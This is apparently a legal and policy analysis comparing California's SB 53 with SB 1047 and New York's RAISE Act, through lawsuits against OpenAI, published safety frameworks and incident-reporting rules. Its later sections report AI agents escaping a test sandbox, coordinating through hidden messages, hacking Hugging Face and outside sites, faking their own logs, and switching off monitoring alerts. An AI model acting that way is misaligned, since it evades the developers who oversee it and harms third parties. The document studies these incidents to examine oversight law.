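SB 53 does not give companies that comply with it immunity from other lawsuits. Miller (2025) reported for the legal news service MLex that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told a legal conference that both developers and users of AI could be liable for harm. Bonta spoke in September 2025, days before the Assembly passed the bill.

Plaintiffs are already testing this in court. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads negligence and strict product liability against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Under strict liability, a maker is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Florida sued too, in June 2026, bringing ten counts and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. By November at least eight states had sued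 OpenAI over harm to children, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence or suicide, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Those cases concern alleged chatbot harm to individuals, and SB 1047 would have added little to them because it dealt with mass casualties and very large losses. Existing law is a poorer substitute for SB 1047 when the harm is a catastrophe. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused their loss. If a terrorist used a model to help design a pathogen, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths and that it had no relationship with the victims. SB 1047 would have defeated much of that argument, because it covered harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused directly.

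An ordinary negligence claim also can't begin until someone has suffered a loss, and by then the company may not have enough money to pay. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five leading AI developers. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a warning that Anthropic gave investors that month. Anthropic wrote that an AI catastrophe might do so much damage that the whole insurance industry could not underwrite the risk. If that is right, the threat of a lawsuit deters too little, because a company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion disaster loses no more in a $500 billion one. A duty that applies before release does not depend on whether the company can pay for the damage afterwards.

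SB 53 may make some negligence cases easier to win. Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a release date. A victim's lawyer could show the jury the framework as evidence that the company itself thought the test necessary. Frameworks from rival companies could show what was normal in the industry. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider both kinds of evidence, but a court could reasonably do so without it.

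However, an AI company could follow its framework, match its competitors, and still be negligent. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

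The Lines complaint also pleads "negligent undertaking," the idea that someone who takes on a task to protect others must do it with care. A published safety framework looks something like such a task, although a court might find its promises too general to count. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who expects to see the framework in court will prefer "we consider appropriate testing" to a list of tests the company must run.

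### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's suit against OpenAI is the best test so far of what existing law can do. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho reported that, by the state's own account, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena. He sued on November 16.

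The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. The title page cites two statutes, but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a whole community shares.

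A claim in the suit could still rest on SB 53 without naming it in the title, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. News reports of the suit mention no such claim. Some of the accusations resemble breaches of SB 53, since the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and ignored its own internal policies. But SB 53 punishes only false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the published framework, and an internal policy on test environments may involve neither.

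The amount the state can win depends on which law it sues under. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so it takes 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

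Fines may matter less to Bonta than making OpenAI return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and obey court orders to end the practices and the nuisance. An order that set conditions for how OpenAI tests its models would impose on one company the kind of safety duty that SB 53 left out. California courts have accepted bold nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against former makers of lead paint. But that paint was still on the walls of people's homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that the hack is over and that it has since tightened its controls.

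OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The statement is a stronger answer to the charge that OpenAI did nothing afterwards than to the charge that it misled people beforehand. A misleading statement would still be misleading even if other companies had the same problem, although the shared problem might bear on whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable by industry standards.

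Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. The hack supports him less clearly than it first appears. The bill's ban on dangerous releases had an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating the models when they escaped. A prosecutor could have argued that testing such models in a leaky environment was not "reasonable" evaluation, but that argument might well have failed.

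Other parts of SB 1047 would have fitted the case better. Its duties of reasonable care, cybersecurity and shutdown started before training. Developers also had to report within 72 hours any incident in which a model's unrequested autonomous behavior or a critical failure of its controls demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Some of the 80 incidents might have met that test, though many may have been too minor. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

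The advocacy groups that sued four days before Bonta rely on the same Unfair Competition Law but are asking for much more. They want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI any further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). SB 1047 was far less restrictive, since it would have allowed any release whose risk was reasonable. Most judges would probably hesitate to grant the groups' request, because they would have to derive a rule for a whole industry from a general law about business practices, without the definitions, tests or auditors in SB 1047.

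In Bonta's case against OpenAI, the clearest loss from SB 1047 is the access to information it would have given him. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. The California Department of Justice also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says its efforts have been transparent. Under SB 1047, Bonta could have demanded the unredacted safety protocol without first opening an investigation, and the auditor's full report once the first yearly audit was finished.

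## Published safety frameworks and how far they bind the companies that write them

Much of what California can hold a developer to under SB 53 depends on the developer's own safety framework. The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The duties to implement and comply go beyond disclosure, so a developer that publishes an excellent framework and then ignores it has broken the law.

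### What a framework must cover

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics. Seven of them concern the handling of risk day to day, and they come down to these questions:

- At what level of dangerous capability could a model pose a catastrophic risk, and how does the company check whether a model has reached it?
- What does the company do to reduce the risk, and how does it review those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself?
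- How does it use outside evaluators?
- How does it keep people inside and outside the company from stealing or altering the weights of unreleased models?
- What internal governance makes sure that staff carry all this out?
- How does it manage catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight?

The other three topics are how the company uses technical standards and industry best practice, responds to critical safety incidents, and updates the framework.

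The question about internal use has come up in practice. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each listed topic, which is an undemanding standard. On outside evaluation, it would be enough to write "We decide case by case whether to hire evaluators." The law doesn't say where a threshold should lie or how far a safeguard must reduce a risk. A framework that skips a topic breaks the law, but one with a thin paragraph on every topic probably does not. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care," but it put no duty of due care into the law.

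### Reports on each model and on internal use

The framework describes a company's general practice. For each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report by the day of release. It may put the required information in a system card, the longer technical document that most large developers already publish with a model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments but doesn't have to publish them in full.

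A substantially modified model also needs a new report, but the company has considerable control over this requirement because its own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A dispute about Google shows why that decision matters. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to evaluate any update that materially increased performance. It first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she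 is right, people used a new frontier model for a week before Google published an assessment of it.

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company, because under the law a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to someone else. For internal use, the law relies on confidential summaries of risk assessments, which large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company that rarely assesses its internal use will have little to summarize. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

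The Office of Emergency Services may also have trouble acting on the summaries of internal risk it receives. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, but it does not list these summaries.

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Investigators can therefore check later whether a redaction was justified or only hid something embarrassing, but they must first obtain the unredacted text.

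The ban on false or misleading statements extends beyond these documents, covering interviews as well as system cards. It applies to statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages that risk. The law excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe, but never asked whether anyone had tested it, would struggle to show that saying so was reasonable.

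### Two companies and one skipped test

SB 53 contains no safety standard of its own, but once a company publishes one, California can fine the company for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated privacy policies similarly, charging companies that broke their own policies with deceiving consumers. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because California doesn't have to show that the broken promise misled anybody. Critics and supporters alike call SB 53 a transparency-only law, which describes its text accurately but is less accurate about how the state can enforce what companies publish.

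Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, both know of a good test of whether a model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. Alder writes in its framework, "We will run this test before every release." Birch writes in its own, "We may run tests such as this one before a release." Each company then falls behind schedule on a new model and releases it without running the test.

Alder has failed to comply with its framework and could owe up to $1 million. Birch has complied with its own, even though both models pose the same danger to the public. If Alder admitted in a transparency report that it skipped the test, the report would be truthful but would also be evidence of the breach. Birch could be penalized only if it misled people, for example by announcing that it tests every model thoroughly for biological risks.

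If Birch had promised to run the test "where appropriate," the state could argue that the test was plainly appropriate for a model trained on a large amount of biology. Birch would answer with a memo from its safety team explaining why it was not. The state might win, but it would need experts, internal documents and a judge willing to second-guess the company, whereas against Alder it would need only the framework and proof that nobody ran the test.

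xAI once made a promise of Alder's kind. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Had it been, and had Grok Code Fast 1 been a frontier model under the law, a prosecutor could have compared two numbers and asked where the framework mentioned an exception for coding.

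### How a company may change its rules

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate." When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The developer doesn't need the state's approval, even for a change that weakens the framework.

The law also sets no standard for a good justification. A company could apparently justify dropping a test by writing that its competitors do not run it and that it was delaying releases. But a false justification carries some risk. If Alder dropped the pathogen test to save time but wrote that newer science had made it obsolete, that justification could itself be a misleading statement about how Alder manages catastrophic risk. A published reason at least gives outsiders a claim to check when they judge whether a change is an improvement or a retreat.

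Because the 30 days run from the change, Alder could drop the test on June 1, release its model on June 2 and publish the revised framework on July 1. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds Alder in June. On a strict reading, Alder must follow its published framework, so the old promise holds until Alder publishes the revised one. A more lenient judge might reply that the Legislature would hardly have allowed 30 days for publication if a change had no effect until it was published. The strict reading fits the law's purpose better, since the public learns very little from a framework that a company can secretly amend. On either reading, if Alder changed the framework on June 10, that would not excuse releasing the model without the test on June 2.

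Companies can also bind themselves to a process for changing their frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and other laws, commits it to sending material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI would breach its framework if it made a material change without telling them. But the two bodies receive updates "for oversight," and the framework doesn't say that either can block one.

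### Reasons to promise little

Companies already have a reason to promise less because they risk negligence suits, and SB 53 adds the threat of a fine. A company that turns its best practices into binding promises takes on legal risk that a less careful rival avoids.

A company may also have an honest reason for being vague, which is to leave itself room to adopt better tests. A test that is informative in January may be useless by December because every new model passes it or because researchers have found a better one. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little, since the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

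Changing science alone is a harder explanation to accept for Anthropic and OpenAI, because each made one document its legal framework and kept a separate, more detailed one. If the science were the whole reason for vagueness, the voluntary document should have been vague too. Gallagher writes that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In her account, the compliance document is much thinner and defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. "Thinner" is a critic's word, since she writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises and campaigns to hold them to those promises.

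OpenAI's older, voluntary document is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the newer one as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The legal framework is a mixture of firm and loose promises:

| What OpenAI's legal framework says | What would break it |
|---|---|
| It will publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days | Missing the deadline |
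| If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards | Releasing it anyway, though OpenAI judges what is acceptable |
| It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Leaving out the tiers when they were plainly practicable |
| It "may solicit" advice from outside experts | Almost nothing |

The firmest promise in the table repeats what SB 53 already requires. The second promise matters more because it lets California enforce something like the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. If OpenAI's staff concluded in writing that a model's risk was unacceptable and the company released it without further safeguards, the state could seek a fine, which gives a company in that position a strong reason not to put the conclusion in writing.

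OpenAI's legal framework also has limited reach inside the company. Its procedures apply to released models and only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where they address the risk of a model evading oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models in a test environment.

SB 53 partly covers voluntary documents. If Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it was already applying a safeguard against catastrophic risk when it was not, that could be a false statement under the law. But SB 53 doesn't generally punish a company that sincerely promises a safeguard in a voluntary policy and drops it a year later.

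### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework in violation of SB 53. The first accusation came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding one.

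*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks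 for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The timing of OpenAI's explanation is the weakest part of its case. OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model, so nobody outside the company could have known about it before the release. If the rule was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it first. A court might still sympathize, because judges tend to be cautious about imposing penalties under unclear rules. But they also usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework.

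A specific framework also makes precise accusations possible. In the February dispute, The Midas Project could make one only because OpenAI had written down which safeguards should apply at each rating.

The second accusation came in September, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the new law, SB 53, at least three times during the year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had undertaken to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers and no sections corresponding to the four risks.

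OpenAI published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but allegedly not under the newer framework that bound it. It gave Astra the highest rating, "critical," for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

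The strength of the accusation depends on the kind of risk, and it is weakest for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework calls its approach to that risk exploratory and never defines the tiers, and SB 53 does not count manipulation as a catastrophic harm. Manipulation seems to be included because the document also serves the European Union's code of practice. For cyberattacks, OpenAI can argue that it made the same assessment under another name, since its top tier describes a model that carries out advanced attacks without human help, which is roughly what "critical" means.

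Loss of control is the hardest risk for OpenAI to explain away. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this risk, so OpenAI can't easily point to results published there. In its legal framework, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra under that framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by the day of release. If it made none, it apparently did not do what the framework describes.

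OpenAI could reply that it published the summary somewhere other than the system card, since its framework uses a different name, the Safety and Security Model Report, for the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Or it could reply that the loss-of-control tiers, most of which it also calls exploratory, were not yet "practicable" to use, though that would explain the missing tiers better than it would explain a missing assessment. Neither reply is absurd, and the attorney general could test both by asking for the documents.

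It is unclear whether he has done so. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Two weeks after the September accusation, the office served its subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that nobody should "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." Neither Barmann nor Boone mentions any separate action over the missing tiers.

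The duty to follow one's own framework therefore has little practical force so far. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so its accusations have brought OpenAI only some bad publicity and perhaps some legal work. Every large developer would learn from even one small fine how seriously to take its own wording. Developers might also respond by hedging their frameworks more carefully, unless something else pushed them to be specific.

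### What might make the promises firmer

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are." One remedy is to have someone else write the rules. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to work out the technical methods. She agrees with Ball that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards themselves, but she objects to letting the companies write them. She thinks audits alone wouldn't help much, because an auditor who checks a company against an easy framework will probably pass it.

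SB 53 gives outside standards a small role by requiring a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body agreed on a good test for biological risk, a company that ignored the test would have to publish a framework that revealed this. The requirement is currently weak. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" several standards, which doesn't commit it to following any of them.

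New York's RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 in several ways that bear on vagueness. The law firm Davis Polk reports that a framework there must describe its topics "in detail," words that SB 53 doesn't contain. The differences in how the two states run their laws may matter more:

| | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
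| Ownership | No filing | A statement naming certain owners, renewed every two years and whenever the details change |
| Cost of oversight | No fee for developers | Large developers share the cost |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting standards | Broad power to write rules "as needed" |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | A fine for large developers | A ban with no penalty attached |

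The last row is the exception, since California is stricter there. Davis Polk found that New York's act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce the ban. The act does penalize large developers that misrepresent their compliance with their own frameworks.

The ownership statements help the state identify who is behind a developer, which is useful when the developer is one of several affiliated companies. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will also publish the names of the large developers that have filed. In California, an outsider may have to estimate a company's training compute and revenue to judge whether it must have a framework.

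The new office in the Department of Financial Services will also deal with the companies more than California's emergency officials do. It can refuse a reporting schedule that would leave it uninformed about internal risks for a year, although Davis Wright Tremaine already suggests that clients consider asking for less frequent summaries. Davis Polk notes that the office may pass these summaries to the state attorney general, who can sue. The department has regulated banks' and insurers' cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has experience reading corporate risk documents. From 2028 it must report to the governor and legislative leaders every year and recommend any changes to the act.

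The department's power to write rules is the most promising answer to companies' incentive to be vague. After giving notice and inviting comments, the department could define "in detail". For example, it could require each company to name in its framework every test it uses, state which results would trigger which safeguards, and mark every sentence it considers optional. Birch could still write that it "may" run the pathogen test, but it would have to mark that sentence as optional where customers and reporters could see it.

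A framework can be very detailed and still commit the company to nothing, for example if it lists forty tests that the company "may" run. To make the commitment firm, the department would have to require the tests themselves, and a developer would probably argue in court that the power to implement a disclosure law doesn't include the power to require tests.

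## Incident reporting, tested on the events of 2026

A safety framework describes what a developer plans to do about risk. To learn what actually went wrong, California relies mainly on incident reports, and SB 53 requires one only for a "critical safety incident." The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

| Event | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Theft or tampering: someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results |
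| Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

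Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes any bodily injury, even one broken arm. The threshold is much higher when a person misuses a model that stays under control. If a terrorist got expert help from a model in making a nerve agent and killed ten people, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe.

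Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. Suppose spies steal a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to use the model to attack a hospital. The theft isn't a critical safety incident until it injures someone, so on the law's wording the 24-hour duty has not begun, though a sensible company would call the police anyway.

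The reports are brief. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), found nothing in SB 53 that lets Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

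Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public sees only an anonymized yearly summary. Officials may share the reports with other parts of the state government and with the federal government, after weighing any risk to trade secrets or security. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't let officials alert other developers exposed to the same failure.

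New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of event, so an incident that isn't reportable in California usually won't be reportable in New York either. The main difference is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a developer has 72 hours to report after deciding that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word SB 53 doesn't define. A company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended, which would be harder to argue in New York.

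New York also requires developers to warn the authorities about imminent danger within 24 hours, and those that do must still report to the new oversight office within 72 hours. The office could use its rule-making power to require more information after an incident, which would fill a gap in California's law, where amended reports are optional. The office's first public summary is due in January 2028, a year after California's.

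### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the models to work without internet access, but many of the AI agents running on them got online, shared information with one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's, looking for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found where the others were leaving messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Pho's report for Mission Local.

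Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it announced the connection the next day (OpenAI, 2026). If SB 53 had applied and the reporting period had started on July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to file a confidential report. If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, the deadline would have been July 23. OpenAI's public announcement, which neither law required, came before both deadlines.

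### Whether SB 53 required a report

The hack does not qualify as theft or tampering. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most valuable model weights, SB 53 would have required a report only if death or injury followed.

For the same reason, the events do not qualify as loss of control. The models plainly acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, breaking into computers and taking data, and OpenAI did not notice for days. But nobody has reported that this physically hurt anyone.

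The hack matched two of the three causes listed in SB 53, but it did far too little damage to qualify as a catastrophe. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. The law also counts damage to intangible property, which plausibly includes data. OpenAI described the loss of limited private data and a range of credentials, which is a serious breach, but no public figures suggest damage anywhere near the law's $1 billion threshold.

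Deception is the category that arguably applies, because it doesn't require that anyone was harmed. Pho, citing the independent study by the research group METR, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. LawAI also notes that some agents successfully falsified their transcripts. Falsifying a log is a fairly direct way to mislead whoever is monitoring a system. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to fool the company, but fooling the company can be a way to pass the test.

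The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and some of the unauthorized communication had begun in May, during training. The exception is therefore a weaker defense than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

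OpenAI's best argument is that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to get test answers, and some refused to take part after detecting what the others were doing. The statute also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing in court that the same events revealed no added risk. LawAI thinks a developer can't confidently judge whether deception has materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a good reason not to make a reporting duty depend on that judgment.

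The main model also may not have been a frontier model. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but LawAI found no public data showing whether its training took more than 10^26 operations. If it did not, SB 53 would have encouraged, but not required, OpenAI to report what the model did, however serious the harm. A cautious company could still have filed a report under the deception category and let Cal OES decide whether it belonged there.

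### What officials and legislators said

Cal OES judged that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In the quoted remarks, he did not explain how the office dealt with the deception category.

Other official and press accounts also omit it. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's summary was similar. Under that description the hack obviously fell outside SB 53, but the description omits the one part of the definition that might have required OpenAI to report.

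Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She was talking about compliance with the law in general, so her remark doesn't contradict Snow's conclusion about this incident. She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

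Soon after the hack, Wiener defended SB 53, telling KQED that he still considered the law strong, though he didn't regard the work as finished. By September he was telling Pho that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger a report. The two statements are compatible, since a law can be useful and still miss the most serious AI incident of its first year, but the second seems to imply a weakness in SB 53's definition.

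A spokesperson for Newsom replied to Pho that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would include loss-of-control incidents like this one, according to LawAI. OpenAI also wants California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

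### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI eventually published far more than SB 53 would have required even if the hack had been reportable. On August 26 it released a 37-page technical report, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public would have learned nothing from a "short and plain statement" filed confidentially with Cal OES under the law.

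OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could examine. Fortune reported that they could look only at events from July 7 to July 13, while Mission Local gave the period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods leave out late May, when an internal OpenAI team first saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Pho that the researchers had done a good job, but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures."

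OpenAI did admit some of those failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its account of the missed warnings from OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI wrote that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. These facts are embarrassing for a company to publish, but the public has no independent way to check whether OpenAI left out more embarrassing ones.

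Hugging Face's announcement may also have left OpenAI little choice about going public, because the attack was already public knowledge and the police had a complaint. OpenAI was less open about incidents when no victim had gone public. Pho reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. The term "voluntary disclosure" therefore covers both revealing an incident that was secret and explaining one that people already know about, which are different situations.

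### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of outside organizations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

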